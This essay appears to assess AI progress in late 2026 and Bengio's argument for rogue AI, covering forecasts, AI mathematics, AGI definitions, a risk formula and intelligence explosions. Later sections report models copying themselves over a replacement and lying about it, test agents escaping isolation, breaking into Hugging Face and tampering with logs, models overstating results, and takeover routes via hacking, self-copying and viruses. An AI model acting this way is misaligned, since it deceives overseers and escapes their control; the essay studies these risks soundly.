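| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
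| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

The most striking row is the last, on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, 21 months after researchers had said it would take around 30 years. Formal validation of that result could take several years, but in November AI produced a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the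 end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed it might fall back to the older, slower trend. He had also misread what steady progress looks like on a test. A score that doubles at regular intervals might go from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points will expect 6% next, and their forecasts will be far too low within a few more steps.

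Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in the conclusion, although he is hard on his own forecasts. The six rows in the table are also not independent, because the same models produced most of the results. One surprise about how fast models would improve could explain nearly all the misses. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

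Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. So forecasters have some success predicting what AI will be able to do by extending trends, but they are much worse at predicting what society will do with it. Hinton's mistake about radiologists fits this, since he expected hospitals to change as fast as the technology.

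Some forecasters now expect very early dates. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* includes the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee objects that it doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade it. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps run, is more precise. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would have one when it preferred a research staff made up only of AIs to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

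They moved the date because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. This range is wide for a single company, and since one estimate moved the forecast so far, a later one could move it back.

### Mathematics and physics

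The best argument that AI is near or past human level comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. By mid-November AI had already shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2.

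The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it within a day, after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
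3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several proof-checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Almost nobody expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner the night before asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the date on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035, having been in the 2040s in July. He notes that many users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035.

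AI forecasters did no better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. But when someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%. Its worst mistake was to overlook that people are more likely to ask about a proof when they have heard that one exists. After the announcement, the betting-market odds that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

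The proof is not a clean test of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account, he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting to try this in, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for people. The checks guarantee that the argument is correct but don't explain it, and mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas.

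OpenAI's results from October are better evidence about AI working without an expert's guidance, since most of them came from a single prompt. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model completely solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. That would be about 230 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. Human experts had also failed to solve these problems, so a failure rate of about 94% is not as poor as it sounds. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

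*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open maths problems by how often papers mention them, to test whether AI is solving only easy problems that people had neglected. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

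*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers had at first looked wrong, but the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

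For every physics problem, however, someone had already decided what was worth calculating and stated it precisely, which is often the harder part of research. Mathematicians had also written down exactly what a solution to each of the open problems in mathematics would have to prove.

### Where AI still falls short

AI models do less well on work where the problem isn't so clearly stated. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

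On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, so having them check their own work would not fix these problems. Their best result was on the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

One might try to explain the gap between this test and the physics results by the length of the work. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did with its calculations, and a project has 20 such steps, the chance of getting them all right is

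0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%,

assuming that errors are independent and the model never catches them. That would be a serious handicap, but it isn't what Epoch AI mostly found. The models' main trouble was with judgement, and a model that can't tell which of its findings matters won't improve much by making fewer slips.

A month earlier, Epoch AI had tested whether models could invent a method of training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and compared their best methods with a recent human one that the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their success. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

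This comparison was demanding because the human method was one that had worked, out of all the ideas researchers in the field had tried. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. So the test is better evidence that AI can't yet match the best human research on demand than that AI is worse than an ordinary researcher. Epoch AI's own staff tasks don't have this problem, because its employees routinely do them to the standard required. But these tasks come from one small organisation, and other employers might be easier to satisfy.

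### Why definitions give different verdicts

Whether these systems have reached human level depends on the definition. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in the journal Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that they have, by a definition much less strict than some others. They pointed out that people count as generally intelligent although no person is good at everything, and concluded that an AI shouldn't have to be perfect, know every field or think like a human to count as well.

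| Source of the definition | What AI has to do | Verdict on the AI of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show broad competence like that of an individual person | Reached |
| Bengio | Match people at most cognitive tasks | Depends on which people and which tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | Not reached by GPT-5, the last model they scored |
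| LEAP panel | Outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Probably not reached |
| AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not reached |

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. A model with those marks could prove the Riemann hypothesis without raising its score, because the score is meant to measure how complete a mind is, and more mathematics can't make up for the missing memory. An employer who wanted an assistant to learn the job over several months would care more about the memory than about the proof.

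The LEAP panel's definition includes requirements for both skill and cost. Cost is no longer an obstacle for some tasks, since $3 is far below what a physicist earns in a day. The skill requirement is harder to meet. If models can't do an ordinary employee's work at Epoch AI to the expected standard, they are unlikely to outperform top-10% experts at 90% of all desk work.

Bengio's forecast should be judged by his own definition, but "humans" could mean average adults or professionals, and "tasks" could mean questions that take an hour or projects that take a month. AI now does better than most adults on short, clearly stated questions in most subjects. If that is the standard, human-level AI arrived before Bengio's range began in 2028, an outcome he had given about a 5% chance. If the standard is professionals doing their usual work from beginning to end, AI hasn't reached human level, and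 his range could still prove right.

The second reading fits his purpose better, because he wanted to know when AI could act in the world as effectively as people. To do that, AI needs to manage long projects in which nobody has stated the problem, and it needs the learning abilities he assumes in Hypothesis 2. Current models have those abilities only in part.

### What working systems add to the premise

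Chen's article and Epoch AI's tests can both be right, because AI has reached human level in some abilities and not in others. Feasibility has likewise been shown for some abilities and not others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's discoveries in research mathematics an "existence proof", meaning a real example that shows something is possible. By July 2026 its examples included an autonomous contribution to the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart.

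Nobody needs the brain-as-machine premise any more to argue that machines can have such abilities. Machines have already done original mathematics, with methods, data and computing power that a company could obtain. This shows that such abilities are possible in practice, while the premise could only show that they were possible in principle.

The premise matters more for abilities that AI still lacks. Human researchers can tell which of their results matter, so if brains are machines, there is reason to think other machines could do this too. But the premise doesn't indicate whether current methods will produce that ability, and a failed test can't settle that either. Claude Fable 5's 2% is the result of one model with one budget, and AI researchers had expected the Millennium problems to remain unsolved for another 30 years.

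Researchers could also demonstrate each ability separately without knowing how to build one system that has them all. For example, they could have a proof checker, a chatbot and a program that remembers everything its user has ever typed, but not know how to combine them into a system that learns a job. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied the plan and the setting, and Claude did most of the rest. The OpenAI results needed less human help, but people still chose the 4,000 problems.

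These results don't test whether the brain is a machine, since Claude may prove theorems in ways that no brain does. But they mean that the case for human-level AI depends less on that premise.

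## What the case for rogue AI needs from the premise

In Bengio's case for rogue AI, Hypothesis 1 (the brain is a machine) directly supports only Claim 1, that people could build an autonomous superintelligence. Claim 3 relies on the hypothesis indirectly, because it depends on Claim 1. The two definitions don't use Hypothesis 1, and Hypothesis 2 and Claim 2 stand without it because both are conditional.

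Claim 1 therefore needs another reason to think that such an AI can be built. Part of that reason is that machines can now prove theorems and write software. But a superintelligence would be smarter than people in all areas, and no existing system is evidence that a machine can be.

The case for rogue AI can do without Claim 1, however, because Definition 1 doesn't mention superintelligence. It requires only an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm. A shorter argument is therefore enough:

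1. People can build AI with the skills to cause a catastrophe.
2. They can make it autonomous.
3. If nobody can guarantee that its goals are safe, it is a potentially rogue AI.

### Which skills would be enough

In the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio uses "superdangerous" for a superhuman AI that would seriously threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. The skills he lists are strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, developing new technologies, and coding and hacking. The list includes neither consciousness nor any likeness to a brain. He adds that an AI could be a threat without being completely general or surpassing people at every task.

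His most extreme example is a virus, which has no intelligence and could still destroy humanity. This shows that a catastrophe doesn't require intelligence, but it doesn't show that a moderately capable AI could cause one, because a virus spreads by copying itself through people's bodies and an AI would need some other means. His better example is an AI that is good at language and useless at robotics. It could get people to act for it by paying or manipulating them, and criminals might do the work without knowing who had hired them.

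In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how such skills might combine. A rogue AI that could hack might steal cryptocurrency to pay or bribe people, and might copy itself to computers across the internet, which would make it hard to switch off. They expect any plan for taking control to be complex and take a long time, so the AI would also have to be good at long-term planning. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's Claude could compete with good programmers on tasks of a few hours, but people were still better at longer ones.

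The shorter argument is weakest on planning. It requires AI to manage long projects with little guidance, though not to match people at everything. Epoch AI found the models of late 2026 lacking in a similar ability. Anyone who thinks AI will never be able to manage such projects can still reject the argument at its first step.

Bengio doesn't think people should wait for human-level AI before they worry. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he said in February 2026 that AI has "jagged intelligence", strong in some areas and weak in others, so AGI may not be the next big breakthrough. The article also includes a warning that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. If he is right, AI could become dangerous years before it matches people at most tasks.

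### How Bengio's argument moved away from brains

In the FAQ, Bengio still answered doubts about whether human-level AI is possible by citing a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines. A year later, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered the same doubts without mentioning that consensus. It relied instead on what AI systems could do, with a chart of test scores from 2000 to 2024 that showed them passing human level in one area after another, including image recognition, speech and reading. To people who say that AI will never be conscious or have "true" intelligence, Bengio replied that the danger depends on what a system can achieve and what it intends, regardless of how it works inside.

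A trace of the premise remains in the 2024 essay. Bengio writes that nobody can rule out human-level AI or superintelligence without relying on personal beliefs instead of science, which recalls the "supernatural ingredient" of 2023. But he now claims only that such AI can't be ruled out, and argues that this is reason enough for caution when so much is at stake.

In April 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) cited a more precise trend, METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, had doubled every seven months for five years. Bengio extrapolated that AI would reach human level in about another five years. At that rate, task length would grow about 380-fold in five years, for example from one hour to more than nine working weeks. He acknowledged that METR had measured only one family of tasks, but thought planning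 was the most important ability still separating AI from people.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues also argue from recent progress. They discuss human minds mainly as a design that developers should stop copying. People combine understanding with goals of their own, and they want to build AI that has only the understanding. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio likewise cited private laboratories' rapid progress towards AGI as a reason for changing the direction of his research in 2023.

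Hypothesis 2 has persisted in Bengio's writing more than Hypothesis 1 has. He and his colleagues argue that an AI trained to imitate people could still be more capable than a person, because it learns from almost everyone's writing, can search through far more options, and can run as millions of copies that communicate quickly. In 2023 he had attributed much the same advantages to an imagined computer that learned as well as a human, but now he attributed them to the kind of model that companies were already training.

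Bengio hasn't renounced the premise that the brain is a machine. He probably stopped using it because he had found better evidence. An argument from AI's capabilities can also persuade people who disagree about the nature of the mind, but a trend in test scores is evidence only about the abilities that someone has tested. For untested human abilities, the premise still rules out the possibility that no machine could have them, but not a shortage of data, money or ideas.

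### How much the premise changes the risk

The formula in the FAQ makes it possible to compare the premise with the other parts of the case. It gives the risk of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

P(A), the chance that people will have an affordable recipe for superhuman AI within 10 years, is really three probabilities multiplied together:

- the chance that superhuman AI is possible at all
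- the chance that people will know how to build it within 10 years, if it is possible
- the chance that a midsize company can afford it, if people know how to build it.

P(B) is the chance that someone then deliberately misuses such an AI, P(C) is the chance that someone then makes it dangerously misaligned, and P(D) is the chance that existing defences hold.

The following values are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the three parts of P(A) are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.8, P(B) and P(C) are both 0.5, and P(D) is 0.8. Then

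P(A) = 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456

Risk = 0.456 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.456 × 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 6.8%.

| Change to one value | Risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.8% |
| Possible at all: 0.95 to 0.90 | 6.5% |
| Known within 10 years: 0.6 to 0.3 | 3.4% |
| Dangerous misalignment, P(C): 0.5 to 0 | 4.6% |
| Defences succeed, P(D): 0.8 to 0.6 | 13.7% |

Doubling the doubt about whether superhuman AI is possible, from 5% to 10%, hardly changes the risk. Halving any of the three parts of P(A), such as the chance that superhuman AI comes within 10 years, would halve the risk. The premise matters little here only because most people in this debate already think such AI is very likely to be possible. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that it's possible would get a risk of 0.7%. But the formula covers only superhuman AI, so this person would still have to consider AI that is dangerous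 without being superhuman.

The value of 0.6 for timing is higher than Bengio's estimate implies. If probability is spread evenly across his August 2023 range, the chance of human-level AI within 10 years is about 35%, and using that figure would lower the risk to 4%.

Bengio adds that cutting the number of people with access to the technology by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is roughly right if everyone with access is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of everyone else. The square bracket would then fall from 75% to about 0.14%, a factor of about 540. But people are not equally likely to cause one. Restrictions would probably leave access with large AI companies and armed forces, which have the strongest reasons to build autonomous systems and could produce a rogue AI by accident. For the same reason, it seems wrong to require that a midsize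 company can afford the AI. That requirement makes sense for a lone killer, but a large company could make the mistake in C on its own.

### What the dates do

If regulation and defences stay as they are, as the formula assumes, a delay in superhuman AI only postpones the danger. Lowering the timing value from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the risk in the table, but that is because the formula covers only the first 10 years. If people discover how to build such an AI in the following decade, the risk returns then.

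Delay helps if people use the time to improve defences. If an extra decade of work raised the chance that defences succeed from 80% to 95%, an AI that arrived after that decade would pose a quarter of the risk it would otherwise have posed. Bengio's dates therefore matter a great deal for policy. Treaties and regulators can take decades to set up, as he notes in the 2024 essay, so governments can safely wait for better evidence only if human-level AI is a long way off.

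The claim that such AI is possible doesn't provide this guidance, because it would be just as true if nobody built the AI until 2200.

Uncertainty about dates can also be a reason not to plan around any single date. Bengio and colleagues call their approach "anytime preparedness". They work on quick, partial safety measures and slower, better ones in parallel, so that whenever advanced AI arrives, better protection is available than before. This is sensible when the range of dates covers 15 years, though money spent on the slow measures isn't available for the quick ones.

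### An explosion that needs only research ability

Superhuman AI could arrive much sooner if AI took over AI research. On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). According to Stan, they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that AI systems good at research would build better AI systems, which would do research even faster. If this loop is strong enough, it could compress years of progress into months or less.

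They don't mention brains being machines. Their argument requires AI to match experts in only one field, AI research, where the work is mostly digital and success is easy to measure. As evidence of progress, they cite figures from Anthropic, where AI did 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every three months since 2024, much faster than the rate Bengio used in his talk. If that pace continued, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

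The number of AI researchers could then be enormous. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day, so

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The largest AI companies employ thousands. This is the copying advantage in Hypothesis 2, applied to a single skill. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

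More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, since the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means extra labour speeds up research more, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly. They assume that once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

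Estimates from past AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

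The evidence for these numbers is weak. The ratio of λ to β has to be above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, which may have made the gains from research look larger than they were. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling. The later doublings would therefore have to come from improving existing models or from much faster training. Research may also require judgements that AI can't yet make, such as which findings matter.

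Chan and his colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and present an explosion as a possibility governments should prepare for. GovAI, a research organisation that published a summary, lists measures such as placing auditors inside AI companies and limiting how fast capabilities grow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points out that automation may speed up capabilities relative to safety research, a company's own deliberation and society's ability to respond. An explosion would therefore remove the extra time that makes a later date valuable.

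The premise still plays a small part in this argument. An AI that can do only AI research isn't dangerous in most of the ways Bengio describes, and it would have to build successors with other skills. Chan and his colleagues note that progress must eventually reach physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away they are. If brains are machines, those limits can't be below human ability in any area. But the premise doesn't show whether the loop will start or how long it would last.

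### Defence by other AIs

The argument from Hypothesis 1 to Claim 3 leaves out the possibility that other AIs would help people defend themselves. By the time anyone can build a rogue AI, governments and companies should also have very capable systems, which could repair software flaws, detect new diseases and hunt for copies of the rogue AI. The rogue AI would have to defeat people with this help, which is much harder than defeating the people of 2023.

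This objection belongs in the formula's P(D) term. Bengio's wording of D mentions only "existing defensive measures", so, read literally, it excludes defences built later. If defensive AI raised P(D) from 80% to 95%, the risk in the example would fall from 6.8% to 1.7%, a reduction that few objections to the premise could match.

In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that many safe AIs of similar intelligence should help against a rogue one, and even suggests that an international organisation build a safe superhuman AI for this purpose. He doubts that safe AIs would be enough, mainly because they would have to be trustworthy themselves. If aligning AI is hard, rogue AIs are more likely and reliable defenders are scarcer, so the difficulty affects two parts of the formula.

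This makes the risk higher than the average values suggest. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the square bracket is 0.5 and defences fail 5% of the time. If it is hard, the bracket is 1 and they fail 35% of the time. The averages are still 0.75 and 20%, as in the example, but the risk is now

0.456 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.35) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.6%.

Bengio recommends averaging the whole product over the possible values, and this example shows why: multiplying the averages gives only 6.8%.

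He also worries that a sudden breakthrough could put one developer's AI far ahead of every other, leaving the defenders with weaker systems. An intelligence explosion could produce such a lead, and so could caution, if responsible developers held back their best systems and reckless developers didn't.

Even equally capable defenders might lose, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus. A friendly superintelligence might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. Chan and colleagues agree about biology but are more hopeful about computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital and could speed up together. So defensive AI is a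 good answer to a rogue AI that relies on hacking, but a much weaker one if the rogue AI can get a virus made.

### Goals, autonomy and failed safeguards

A machine with every skill on Bengio's list would not be a rogue AI if it did only what people wanted. In the 2025 talk, Bengio treats the capability to do harm and the intention to do it as separate conditions. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't establish the intention. It implies that machines can have goals, because people do, but not that every intelligent machine must have them or that the goals would be dangerous. Shorter timelines don't establish the intention either, because an AI that arrives in 2030 is no more likely to want power than one that arrives later.

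Bengio and his colleagues look for the source of bad goals in how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, an AI can learn the wrong goal even when the developers reward the right behaviour. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the researchers couldn't tell which goal the AI had learned until they moved the coin.

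A more capable AI might go after the reward itself. Bengio and his colleagues compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once fully grown, can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that understood its own training might try to seize control of the computer that records its rewards, and then try to stop people from switching it off. This depends on the AI continuing to seek reward after training. The coin experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because the AI in that experiment had learned to pursue a place rather than a reward.

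Pretraining could also give a model bad goals, because the model learns to imitate people, who lie and want to survive. In a test by Apollo, which Bengio describes in the talk, a model found files showing that a new version was going to replace it. It copied itself over the new version, and when the tester asked what had happened, it pretended not to know. The researchers had set up the situation, so the test shows that a model can behave like this but not how often one would outside a laboratory.

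Developers choose whether to build autonomous AI. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, since an AI that can work for days without help can replace more labour. Autonomy is also easy to add to a system that only answers questions. Someone can ask the system what to do next, carry out the answer, tell it the result and ask again.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these conditions can come together. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They had enough skill and autonomy to get past the safeguards, even though AI still fell short of the stricter definitions of human level. They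 did nothing close to catastrophic harm, and their goals seem to have come from the tests.

Bengio's recent work is mostly about goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers intending it. His proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could also check the actions of other AIs and block those likely to do harm. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast he thinks an AI trained to be honest can also be made safe. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this research had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

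His view of the brain had not changed, and his greater hope did not come from expecting AI to arrive later. In the formula, success would mainly lower P(C), the chance of dangerous misalignment. But even if P(C) were zero, the risk in the example would be 4.6%, because someone could still deliberately use such an AI to cause a catastrophe. A monitor that blocks harmful actions protects people only from AIs whose operators agree to install it.
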